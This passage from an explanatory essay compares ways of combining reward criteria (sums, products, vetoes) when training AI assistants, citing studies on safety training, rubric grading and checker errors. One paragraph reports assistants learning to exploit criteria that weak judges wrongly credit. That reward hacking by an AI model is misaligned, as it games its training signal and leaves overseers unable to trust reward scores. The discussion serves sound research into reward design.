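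The product also makes helpfulness worth less in an unsafe answer, much as courtesy and extra toppings added less satisfaction in the dirty pizzeria. If both designs used the same probabilities, the product would rank answers the same way as the flattened sum, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But the flattened sum penalizes severe failures more heavily. Lowering s from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the flattened sum by 2.3 points but hardly changes the product.

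Helpfulness in this system includes explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative, so an assistant can earn a high reward without answering in full. In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared this training with an older method that taught models either to comply or to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the older method's. The reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the model trained with the older method more helpful in 30%.

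The failures were also milder. Among unsafe answers about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. But the two models differ in many other ways. Even the controlled experiment replaced the whole safety-training procedure, and Yuan and colleagues don't report a version that added the two scores instead of multiplying them. The effect of multiplying the scores is therefore unknown.

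### Objections to vetoes

One objection is that a veto gives training too little to learn from. Many current algorithms generate several answers to a prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If an assistant avoids inventing papers in only 5% of its summaries, there is a 66% chance that all eight summaries in a group get zero, and the assistant then learns nothing from that prompt. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, favor weighted criteria because they give partial credit in such cases.

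The drawback can be smaller than this suggests. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all criteria into one all-or-nothing group, about two thirds of the groups of answers received identical rewards. Yet appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with several groups of criteria, and coverage fell only from 35.0 to 33.5. Developers can also begin with partial credit and add the veto once the assistant passes often enough. This is supported by the distinction that Tyagi, Guo and colleagues draw in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* between how important a criterion is to people and how useful it currently is for training.

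Errors in detecting failures are a more serious problem. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of real papers as invented. A summary with ten real papers then has a 40% chance of a veto, while one with three has a 14% chance. Training would teach the assistant to cite fewer papers. Real checkers can be less accurate, since the combined cost model in *Safe RLHF* classified about 86% of answers correctly.

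Missed failures are harmful too, because the assistant learns to exploit whatever the checker overlooks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that weak judges often gave credit for criteria that stronger judges rejected, and that assistants exploited this more as training went on. Weak judges commonly accepted answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion. Grouping criteria creates more multi-part criteria, so it requires a better judge. Stronger judges didn't solve the problem when the rubric left out important failures. For example, a veto on citing papers that don't exist would miss a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

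It is best to reserve vetoes for failures that a computer can check reliably. Citing a paper that doesn't exist is a good candidate, because a program can search several databases for the paper and ask for a second check before applying the veto. Mistakes in the rubric are also partly avoidable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models write criteria independently, and the method keeps only the criteria that most of the models support. If a known good answer fails an essential criterion, the method treats the criterion as a mistake. For failures that are a matter of degree, a graded penalty like OpenAI's does less damage than a veto when the judge is wrong.

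The third objection is that a veto imposes one group's must-be attributes on everyone. Physicians may consider a missing warning unacceptable, while a patient who has heard it ten times finds it irritating. Weighted sums also impose someone's priorities, but users who care about other qualities of the answer can still influence the result. A veto ignores those users' preferences once the answer fails, so a failure that only a minority minds could decide which answers everybody gets.

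This objection is strong for matters of taste and weaker for harm to other people, where users' satisfaction is the wrong standard. For attributes that affect only the user, developers could offer a choice. A doctoral student could require real citations, while a novelist who wants a convincing bibliography for a fictional professor could turn that requirement off.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

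Designers made most of the important choices in these systems. Gunjal and colleagues chose their weights by hand, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend theirs based on benchmark results. Wang and colleagues selected reference levels that seemed good enough and achievable. OpenAI's safety score follows the company's own policy. Physicians judged medical quality for HealthBench and crowdworkers judged harm for *Safe RLHF*, but neither group judged what leaves a user satisfied or dissatisfied. None of these teams appears to have derived its weights or thresholds from satisfaction ratings or a Kano survey.

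In OpenAI's human evaluation, three to five reviewers who hadn't seen the policy judged each pair of answers using their own idea of safety. When they weighed safety and helpfulness together, they more often preferred the new model. This is evidence in favor of the finished assistant, but many other reward formulas might have produced one that they liked equally well.

Users' ratings could replace some of the guesswork. They could identify a summary that leaves most readers neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, which would be a better reference for Wang and colleagues' formula than a percentile of the model's own output. Ratings of the four summaries in the running example would also help choose between the rules. If insight raised satisfaction equally whether the citations were real or invented, a sum would be enough. If it helped less with invented citations, a product would fit better. Users'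 satisfaction would justify a veto only if insight didn't help at all with invented citations.
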